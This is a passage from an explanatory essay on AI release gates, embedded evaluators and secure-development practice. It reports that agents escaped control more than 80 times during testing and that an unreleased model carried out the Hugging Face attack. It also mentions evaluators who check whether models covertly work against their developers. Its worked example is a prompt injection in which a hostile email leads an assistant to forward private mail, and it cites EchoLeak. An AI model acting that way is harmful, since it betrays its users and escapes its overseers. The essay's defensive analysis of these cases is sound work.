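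OpenAI reasons that a competitor's unsafe release raises the danger everyone faces and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If criminals can get the same help from an unprotected model, refusing them in ChatGPT prevents little harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since replaced, contained a similar clause. Anthropic argued that its own models would then add little risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

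The argument is strongest if attackers can easily switch between the two models. It is weaker if the unprotected model is less capable, costs more or is hard to obtain, because the careful company's safeguards would still stop some attackers.

The conditions also leave a lot of room to weaken safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 50%, OpenAI could go down to 55% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk might prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition has been met. If five developers each relaxed their rules and added 2% to the total risk, each could call its own contribution small, though together they would have added 10%.

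OpenAI's clause is uncomfortably similar to the Chinese retailer's aim of being second worst. But OpenAI has to announce the change, so outsiders can dispute its reasons, while the retailer hoped nobody would notice. A legal minimum for every developer would remove much of the need for such clauses, at least where regulators could enforce it.

### Protection for outside researchers

Independent researchers can choose their own questions, but testing a product without permission is risky. Developers' terms of service often prohibit attempts to get around safeguards, and a developer can suspend a researcher's account or threaten legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily commit not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules for disclosing what they find, and to protect these researchers'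 accounts from suspension.

The second promise needs care, because a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let trusted independent bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies. This would also stop a company from giving access only to researchers it expects to be friendly.

Under such an arrangement, researchers would find their own funding, set their own scope and publish after giving the developer time to fix any faults. They could not stop a release, because most of them would first see the product when everyone else did. They would influence the gate mainly indirectly, because a company that expects outsiders to find and publish a fault has less to gain from a weak test of its own.

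Government testers can see a product earlier and don't depend on a developer's fees, but they answer to officials with their own concerns. They may also lose control over publication, as with the unpublished report on NIST's 2024 exercise.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but is employed by another organisation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this access because, until recently, they often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, has an interest in the argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but it is right about the timing.

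In September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations:

- Apollo Research is to examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
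- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Transluce and Goodfire have different financial arrangements with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than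 $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

An evaluator that refuses payment may still be reluctant to offend a developer if it hopes to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, though they have not settled the details.

OpenAI keeps considerable control over the scope. Transluce can request more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable when outsiders will see valuable secrets, but it could also exclude inconvenient critics.

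METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run and the agreed access. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The access covers agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relies on a TechCrunch report. OpenAI can withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material might look bad. It also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest people.

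If another employee approaches the Apollo team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule could discourage the employees with the most to tell from coming forward. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

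The assessors may publish their findings, within limits, and Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned only from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

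Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar redactions. It will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which makes an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI. But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because an unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

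None of the assessors can stop a release; they can only escalate concerns. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and can raise disputes about access or redactions there. The full board can reverse a release decision, so an assessor's finding could eventually lead to a release being stopped, but only if the directors act on it.

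Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks its partners are credible and its investigations valuable, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's September pledge. Transluce likewise says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. The programme still gives outsiders evidence they could not have obtained by testing a finished product. If OpenAI follows up with broader access in 2027, the narrow start will look like reasonable caution.

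In a discouraging early sign, EconoTimes reported on December 4 that Apollo had accused OpenAI of narrowing the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and Apollo's promised reports should give a fuller account. If they describe such limits, a finding of no problems would apply to that part of the training, not to OpenAI's models in general.

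### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, the day OpenAI announced the four assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the attack resulted from a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with a community.

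California alleges that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security measures could not reliably contain them, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its work and lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

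Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit became public. The missed warnings in May and June fit Bonta's account of a company in a hurry, but they could also mean that staff misunderstood what they were seeing. Internal messages about schedules and launch dates would help to distinguish the two explanations, and a court case might bring those messages out.

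California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, far too little to affect a launch date. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter much more, because managers could not waive it when a deadline approached. But the suit may also make developers less willing to record their own failures, since the figure of 80 came from OpenAI. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce that problem, provided that companies lost more by hiding an incident than by admitting it.

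## How does secure software development differ, and what carries over to AI?

Software companies faced pressure to ship long before AI companies did, and many concluded that security work should not start with a test just before launch. Companies that follow secure-development practice spread the work over requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance. They still attack the product near the end of development, mainly to check whether the earlier work succeeded.

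### From requirements to maintenance

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is a well-documented example. Lipner and Howard, who worked at Microsoft, described it in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). The email assistant can illustrate what each phase would involve.

Security work starts before anyone writes code. A central security team assigns the product team an adviser, known at Microsoft as a "security buddy", who stays with the project until release. The adviser reviews plans and explains which security milestones and release criteria the product must meet, so that they don't surprise the team near launch. For the email assistant, the adviser might ask whether the first version needs to send mail.

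In the design phase, engineers write a threat model for each component. They list what the component must protect, how someone could reach it, and how likely harm is, then choose countermeasures. The assistant's engineers would list private mail as something to protect and incoming messages as a way to reach it. They would then have a good chance of noticing, months before a red team did, that strangers can write text the model will read.

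Lipner and Howard assume that some faults will remain whatever the engineers do, so the design must also limit the damage. Software should run with the fewest permissions it needs, and features that few people use should be off by default. An email assistant designed this way might ship with sending turned off and access to only one mail folder. Engineers also keep a record of the attack surface, which is all the points where an attacker could try to get in. The record helps them notice when a new feature, such as reading calendar invitations, adds another entry point.

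During coding, engineers follow coding standards and review one another's work. They also use fuzzing and static analysis, which scans code for dangerous patterns without running it. They use the threat model to decide which code needs the most attention.

Once the software has all its features and outside users are trying it, the team holds a "security push", with further code review and security testing. Microsoft introduced the push in early 2002, when Windows Server 2003 and several other products had already reached this stage, so the timing was partly an accident. The company kept the push there because a late review covers the finished version, including old code that nobody had changed.

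The Final Security Review follows, two to six months before the software is finished. A team independent of the developers gives them a questionnaire and interviews them. The team rechecks bugs that were first reported as security problems but later dismissed, which makes it harder to play down a finding. It also checks whether the product would withstand attacks recently reported against similar software, and for a major version it requires a penetration test. Lipner and Howard write that the review is "not simply a pass/fail exercise", and that finding every remaining vulnerability would be infeasible. The review gives managers an overall picture of how well the product is likely to resist attack and enough time to act on it, whereas OpenAI's testers reportedly had only days with o3.

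In the SDL, as outlined at ACSAC, a computer security conference, reviewers revisit the threat models during both the security push and the final review. After release, the company uses lessons from security incidents to revise its tools and processes.

The late test therefore checks the earlier steps. If a penetration tester gets private mail out of the assistant, either the engineers never listed hostile mail as a threat, or they listed it and their countermeasure failed. The company needs better threat modelling in the first case and a better countermeasure in the second. If it had done no earlier work, it would have only the leak to repair.

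Lipner and Howard report that outsiders found significantly fewer vulnerabilities in software that had gone through the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) than in software that had not. The data come from Microsoft, which introduced many practices together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

### The current standards

Microsoft designed the final review for software that took months or years to finish. A Microsoft text reposted as Telkom University's *Microsoft Security Development Lifecycle (SDL)* says that companies now update some services several times a day. One large review can't keep up with that, so Microsoft now measures security continuously. The encyclopedia article *Security Development Lifecycle* lists ten practices in the newer SDL. Security testing is seventh, and the others include training, monitoring, and securing software from suppliers.

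In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the SDL to security problems specific to AI. The company says the extension goes "far beyond a checklist" and combines research, policy and standards with cooperation between teams.

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) covers similar topics for organisations of any kind. In December 2025, NIST published a draft of the framework's next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025). In August 2026, NIST's website still listed version 1.1, from 2022, as final. The draft has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. It adds practices for continued improvement and reliable updates. Organisations choose which practices to adopt based on their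 risks.

Several details of the draft would suit an AI product. Booth and colleagues count "incorrect trust assumptions" as vulnerabilities, along with coding errors. An assistant that takes instructions from a stranger's email has this kind of vulnerability. They also suggest that companies decide which classes of flaw each gate should check for. The email company could require every feature that reads outside material to pass a test for prompt injection, whether or not the last red team attacked that feature. Booth and colleagues also suggest making one leader or leadership team responsible for the whole secure-development process, including the release, which would make whoever approves the launch answerable for careless design too.

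NIST has also finished a profile of the framework for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, the profile adds practices and recommendations specific to developing AI models. It supplements the main framework, so the email company would still need the ordinary practices for its login system, mail filter and other code.

### "Penetrate and patch"

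McGraw and other critics use "penetrate and patch" to describe the habit of attacking a finished product, repairing what the attackers found and shipping it. They object that a pass reveals little, which is the point of McGraw's term "badness-ometer", and they also object to what companies do after a failure.

Synopsys, a company that sold security products and services, gives the example of hired hackers who find five bugs in a week and report four, of which the company that hired them manages to repair two. The product still has three known bugs, one of which only the hackers know about. Synopsys adds that repairs this late are usually too expensive, and that some are only "configuration Band-Aids" that don't correct how the product was built. It suggests that late tests are popular partly because outsiders can run them quickly without knowing much about the software.

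Some faults are also hard to find by attacking a finished system. SANS lists design flaws, back-end encryption problems, and bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous events, and recommends looking for them through design review, code review or static analysis. It also warns that a team facing a late gate will naturally tell the testers as little as possible, which makes hiring them much less useful.

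Synopsys and SANS both want to keep penetration testing. It is good at finding mistakes in how a company has configured and installed its software, and developers can't easily dismiss a vulnerability that someone has just exploited. Synopsys advises using the penetration test to show that training, design review and code review have produced the expected quality. This advice is sensible, although Synopsys had an interest in selling companies more than a single test.

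### How Android removed a class of faults

Google's experience with Android, its phone operating system, is good evidence for prevention. Many of Android's worst vulnerabilities were memory-safety faults, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. An attacker can sometimes use such a fault to take control of a device. In the programming languages C and C++, avoiding these faults is largely up to the programmer, whereas memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically.

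Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages while leaving most of the old code alone. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety faults fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. The number of these faults also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 for 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024), so the share fell not only because other faults became more common. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share was below 20% by November 2025.

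This happened even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google explains that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average and disappear at a constant rate, the share left after five years is e<sup>−5/2.5</sup>, or about 14%, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. That is the top of Google's range, and the bottom, 3.4 times, uses lifetimes from a study of open-source software. Once engineers stop adding vulnerabilities of this kind, the number remaining falls even if nobody rewrites the old code.

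Google previously relied on patching known faults, adding defences that made faults harder to exploit, and searching for faults with tools such as fuzzers. All three helped, but each required continual work, and people still found vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed code.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, compared with 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure is rough because it comes from a single fault in about five million lines. But even if there were four more undiscovered faults, the rate would be one per million lines, a thousandth of the C and C++ rate.

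Engineers caught the one Rust fault before it reached a public release. Another of Android's defences would have made the fault impossible to exploit anyway, which shows why Google keeps several layers of protection. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections where programmers can bypass some of the language's checks.

The safer language, Rust, also seems to have saved work. Engineers reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review. In the care model, this is a lower cost of care (c), so a team avoids more faults with less effort. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, but this was not an experiment. Teams may have chosen Rust for parts that suited it, and Google was improving its older code at the same time.

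### Do late faults cost far more to repair?

Advocates of early security work often claim that a fault costs far more to repair the longer it stays in the software. Synopsys makes this claim, and Booth and colleagues write that addressing security earlier generally takes less effort and money.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every reference to the claim to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm or to related work. Boehm's data came from large projects of the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards, and suggested that the cost of a repair could rise about a hundredfold even before delivery. One later table cited nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

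Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged their work in minutes. The median coding fault took 10 minutes to resolve in code review, 13 in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing. The median requirements fault took 13 minutes in the earliest review and 24 in system testing. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The one clear exception was faults from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes in the earliest review and 24 in unit testing, when developers test small pieces of code, a threefold increase that is far smaller than a hundredfold one.

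The projects were mostly small or medium-sized, and all used the Team Software Process, a method that involves frequent reviews and was developed by the employer of two of the researchers. These teams may have been unusually good at keeping late repairs simple. The researchers did not separate serious faults from trivial ones. They suggest that the old claim may still hold for very large or complex systems. Their data stop before delivery, so they can't show what a fault costs once it reaches users.

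The study measured how much work repairs took, not how long they delayed a release. A repair to the email assistant might take 16 minutes and still hold up the launch for a week while testers repeat their attacks. A late repair won't necessarily take a hundred times as much work as an early one, but a company can still expect a late finding to disrupt its schedule. Android is a better argument for early work. Its engineers prevented most faults of one kind by changing how they wrote new code, after years of searching for individual faults had not done so.

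### Three repairs for the email assistant

A red team might find that a hostile message makes the assistant forward private mail to a stranger. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a real product. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, meant that a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Microsoft's long experience with the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) had not kept this fault out of the product, although the public record describes it as patched.

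The email company has three possible repairs:

| Repair | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the testers' message | That wording and close copies of it | Perhaps an afternoon's work | Other wordings and languages |
| Train the model to resist hidden instructions | Many attacks of this kind, including some that nobody has tried | Training data, computing time and a new round of tests; the model may also ignore some legitimate requests | Attacks that still work occasionally |
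| Stop the assistant from sending without approval | Unapproved sending, whatever the attack | An extra step for users and less automation | Users who approve without reading, and other ways for data to leave |

Blocking the message is worth doing because it is quick, but it is only a patch. SANS advises developers who learn of one or two examples of a vulnerability to expect more of the same kind and look for them.

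Training goes further, but Gray Swan's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that it isn't a guarantee. If the email company rents its model, it also depends on the supplier to do the training.

The approval step leaves the model just as vulnerable to manipulation. A hostile message can still cause it to draft an email to a stranger, but the email is sent only if the user approves it. Sinha and colleagues recommend this kind of design, which doesn't depend on a perfectly secure model. They note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts with the right controls.

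For this to work, engineers must put the approval step in ordinary code that the model can't change. If they only instruct the model to ask before sending, an attacker could override that instruction with a hostile message. The approval window must also show the true recipient and any attachments, and the assistant must have no other way to send data to outsiders, such as through websites it visits.

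The repairs work better together. Suppose that after training, 5% of hostile messages still fool the model, and that users approve 20% of the resulting drafts. Then 1% of hostile messages succeed. An attacker could try to raise that rate by making the drafts look routine, so that more users approve them.

Users who have to approve thirty messages a day will soon stop reading them. The company could ask for approval only when the recipient is new, which might reduce approvals to two or three a day. But an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account could then receive mail without the user's approval. The company would have to decide whether the convenience was worth that risk.

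A sensible plan would be to block the message immediately, add the approval step before launch, and improve the model's training over time. The approval step matters most for the release decision because it limits what the assistant can do even if the company has overestimated how well the model resists attack. Threat modelling could have led to the same design before the red team started.

### Where the analogy fails

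The approval step is ordinary software, so engineers can read its code and check that nothing is sent without a click. They can't check the model this way because it learned its behaviour from data, and no line of code makes it obey strangers.

According to Sinha and colleagues, AI faults are harder to handle because models succeed and fail in ways people don't predict, and because it is often hard to find out why a particular failure occurred. Common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as an incorrect file permission, whereas a model's failure may come from pieces of training data whose effects appear only much later. Researchers have made some progress in interpreting how models work internally, but not enough for developers to review a model as they would review code.

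Developers also lack a complete specification of how an AI system should behave. A tester of a login page knows that a wrong password should never work, but nobody can write an equally complete rule for what makes a drafted email honest, helpful and tactful. The company can specify some behaviour exactly, such as never sending an email without approval, but it has to judge much of the rest from examples.

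Engineers also often can't fix one fault in a model without changing its other behavior. When they correct a file's access setting, they change one line and can usually tell what else depends on it. But if they retrain a model to ignore instructions in emails, it may also start ignoring a user who asks it to follow the steps in a colleague's message. Testers therefore have to repeat earlier tests as well as check the original fault. AI developers also have no way of building models that reliably rules out prompt injection from the start, as Rust does for many memory errors.

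Some of these differences are matters of degree. Ordinary software is also hard to inspect when its maker keeps the source code secret. Sinha and colleagues point out that no general patch exists for Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks on the internet, is insecure but too widely used to replace. They argue that AI systems, unlike the internet, aren't yet tied to old, insecure designs, so developers can still standardise on safer ones.

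They also recommend recording an unfixable AI weakness as a class and listing each attack separately under it. The email company might otherwise record fourteen repaired faults when ten of them were examples of a weakness that was still there.

Developers must rely more on testing for a model than for ordinary code, because they can learn less by inspecting the model. But a test covers only a small part of what a model might do. Developers therefore need to test during training as well as before release, as in OpenAI's staged reviews, and to build products that limit the damage from what the tests miss. They can use the usual secure development practices for the ordinary software around the model.

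### Keeping developers responsible

A company can keep its release gate and still give developers good reasons to prevent faults. Five practices could help, though the evidence for them varies.

Testing early and repeatedly, as Ren and colleagues recommended, gives developers time to change a design. But if early repairs are quick, the care model predicts that developers will take less care. Developers should therefore run the early tests themselves, so that they do the work of finding their own faults, and the independent team should test later versions. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. Microsoft requires testing during both coding and the later security push, but the data on the SDL don't isolate the effect of early testing. The study by Menzies and colleagues also gives little reason to expect large savings on repairs.

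Tracing findings to their causes has better support. For each vulnerability testers find, SANS advises developers to ask why it was there and what they missed in design, coding and review, then to apply the answer to all their products. Android shows how much a company can gain by removing a cause, and the Fraunhofer study showed that repairing every reported fault isn't enough. Engineers may never learn why a model followed instructions in a hostile message, but they can still find out why it had permission to send mail and why nobody had questioned that permission.

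When the team that made a fault has to repair it, part of the burden falls on the people who could have prevented it. In the care model, a team is more careful when rework is more burdensome. Microsoft applies a similar rule to code. If a reviewer or an automated tool finds a problem, the person who submitted the code must correct it before submitting it again. Microsoft's practice shows that the rule is workable, but not that it makes developers more careful. The rule could also encourage developers to hide weak spots from testers, so a company should treat faults they report more leniently than faults they conceal.

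More than one team may be responsible for a fault in an AI system. Suppose an email company's assistant runs on a supplier's model and follows instructions in a hostile email. The supplier trained the model, but the email company gave it access to private mail. Booth and colleagues suggest naming a group or team as the owner of each project's code. The email company could likewise name an owner for every permission it gives the assistant. That owner would have to deal with the consequences even if the supplier was partly to blame.

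Counting the faults that testers missed helps a company judge its release gate. Suppose testers catch 14 faults in the assistant, and over the next six months users report 6 more that were present during the test. The testers caught at most 70% of the faults, because there may be others that nobody has reported yet. To see whether developers are taking less care, the company should also count the faults in each new feature when it reaches the gate.

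Microsoft and Google have used counts of this kind to judge their development practices. The counts depend partly on how hard people look. Google's count of memory-safety faults rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many vulnerability reports, even though these faults kept falling as a share of all vulnerabilities. AI companies would also need to look for faults that users rarely report, such as flattery. Managers who are punished for every escaped fault also have a reason not to record these faults.

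A safety case changes what developers have to show before a release. Without one, the assistant passes if testers fail to break it. With one, the developers must explain why it is safe enough for its intended use and support each step with evidence. Their main claim might be that a stranger can't obtain private mail by sending the assistant a message. They could support it with four narrower claims:

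- The mail program sends nothing until the user clicks to approve it. Code review and tests can support this.
- The approval window always shows the true recipient and any attachments. Code review and tests can support this too.
- Users notice when a draft is addressed to a stranger. This needs a trial in which some drafts have the wrong address.
- The assistant has no other way to pass mail to outsiders. A list of its permissions and a red-team test can support this.

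The third claim is probably the weakest, and a red team that attacked only the model would have missed it. Once the developers write it down, reviewers can see how much the product's safety depends on it. Careless developers would also have trouble completing the argument, so reviewers might notice the carelessness before anyone ran an attack.

The developers who write a safety case want the product to pass, so they may choose favourable evidence or leave out an awkward assumption. Independent reviewers therefore need to look for flaws in the argument as well as the product. The use of safety cases at Google DeepMind and OpenAI doesn't show whether writing one makes developers more careful. A company could learn more by introducing safety cases for some products before others and comparing the faults that reach the release gate.
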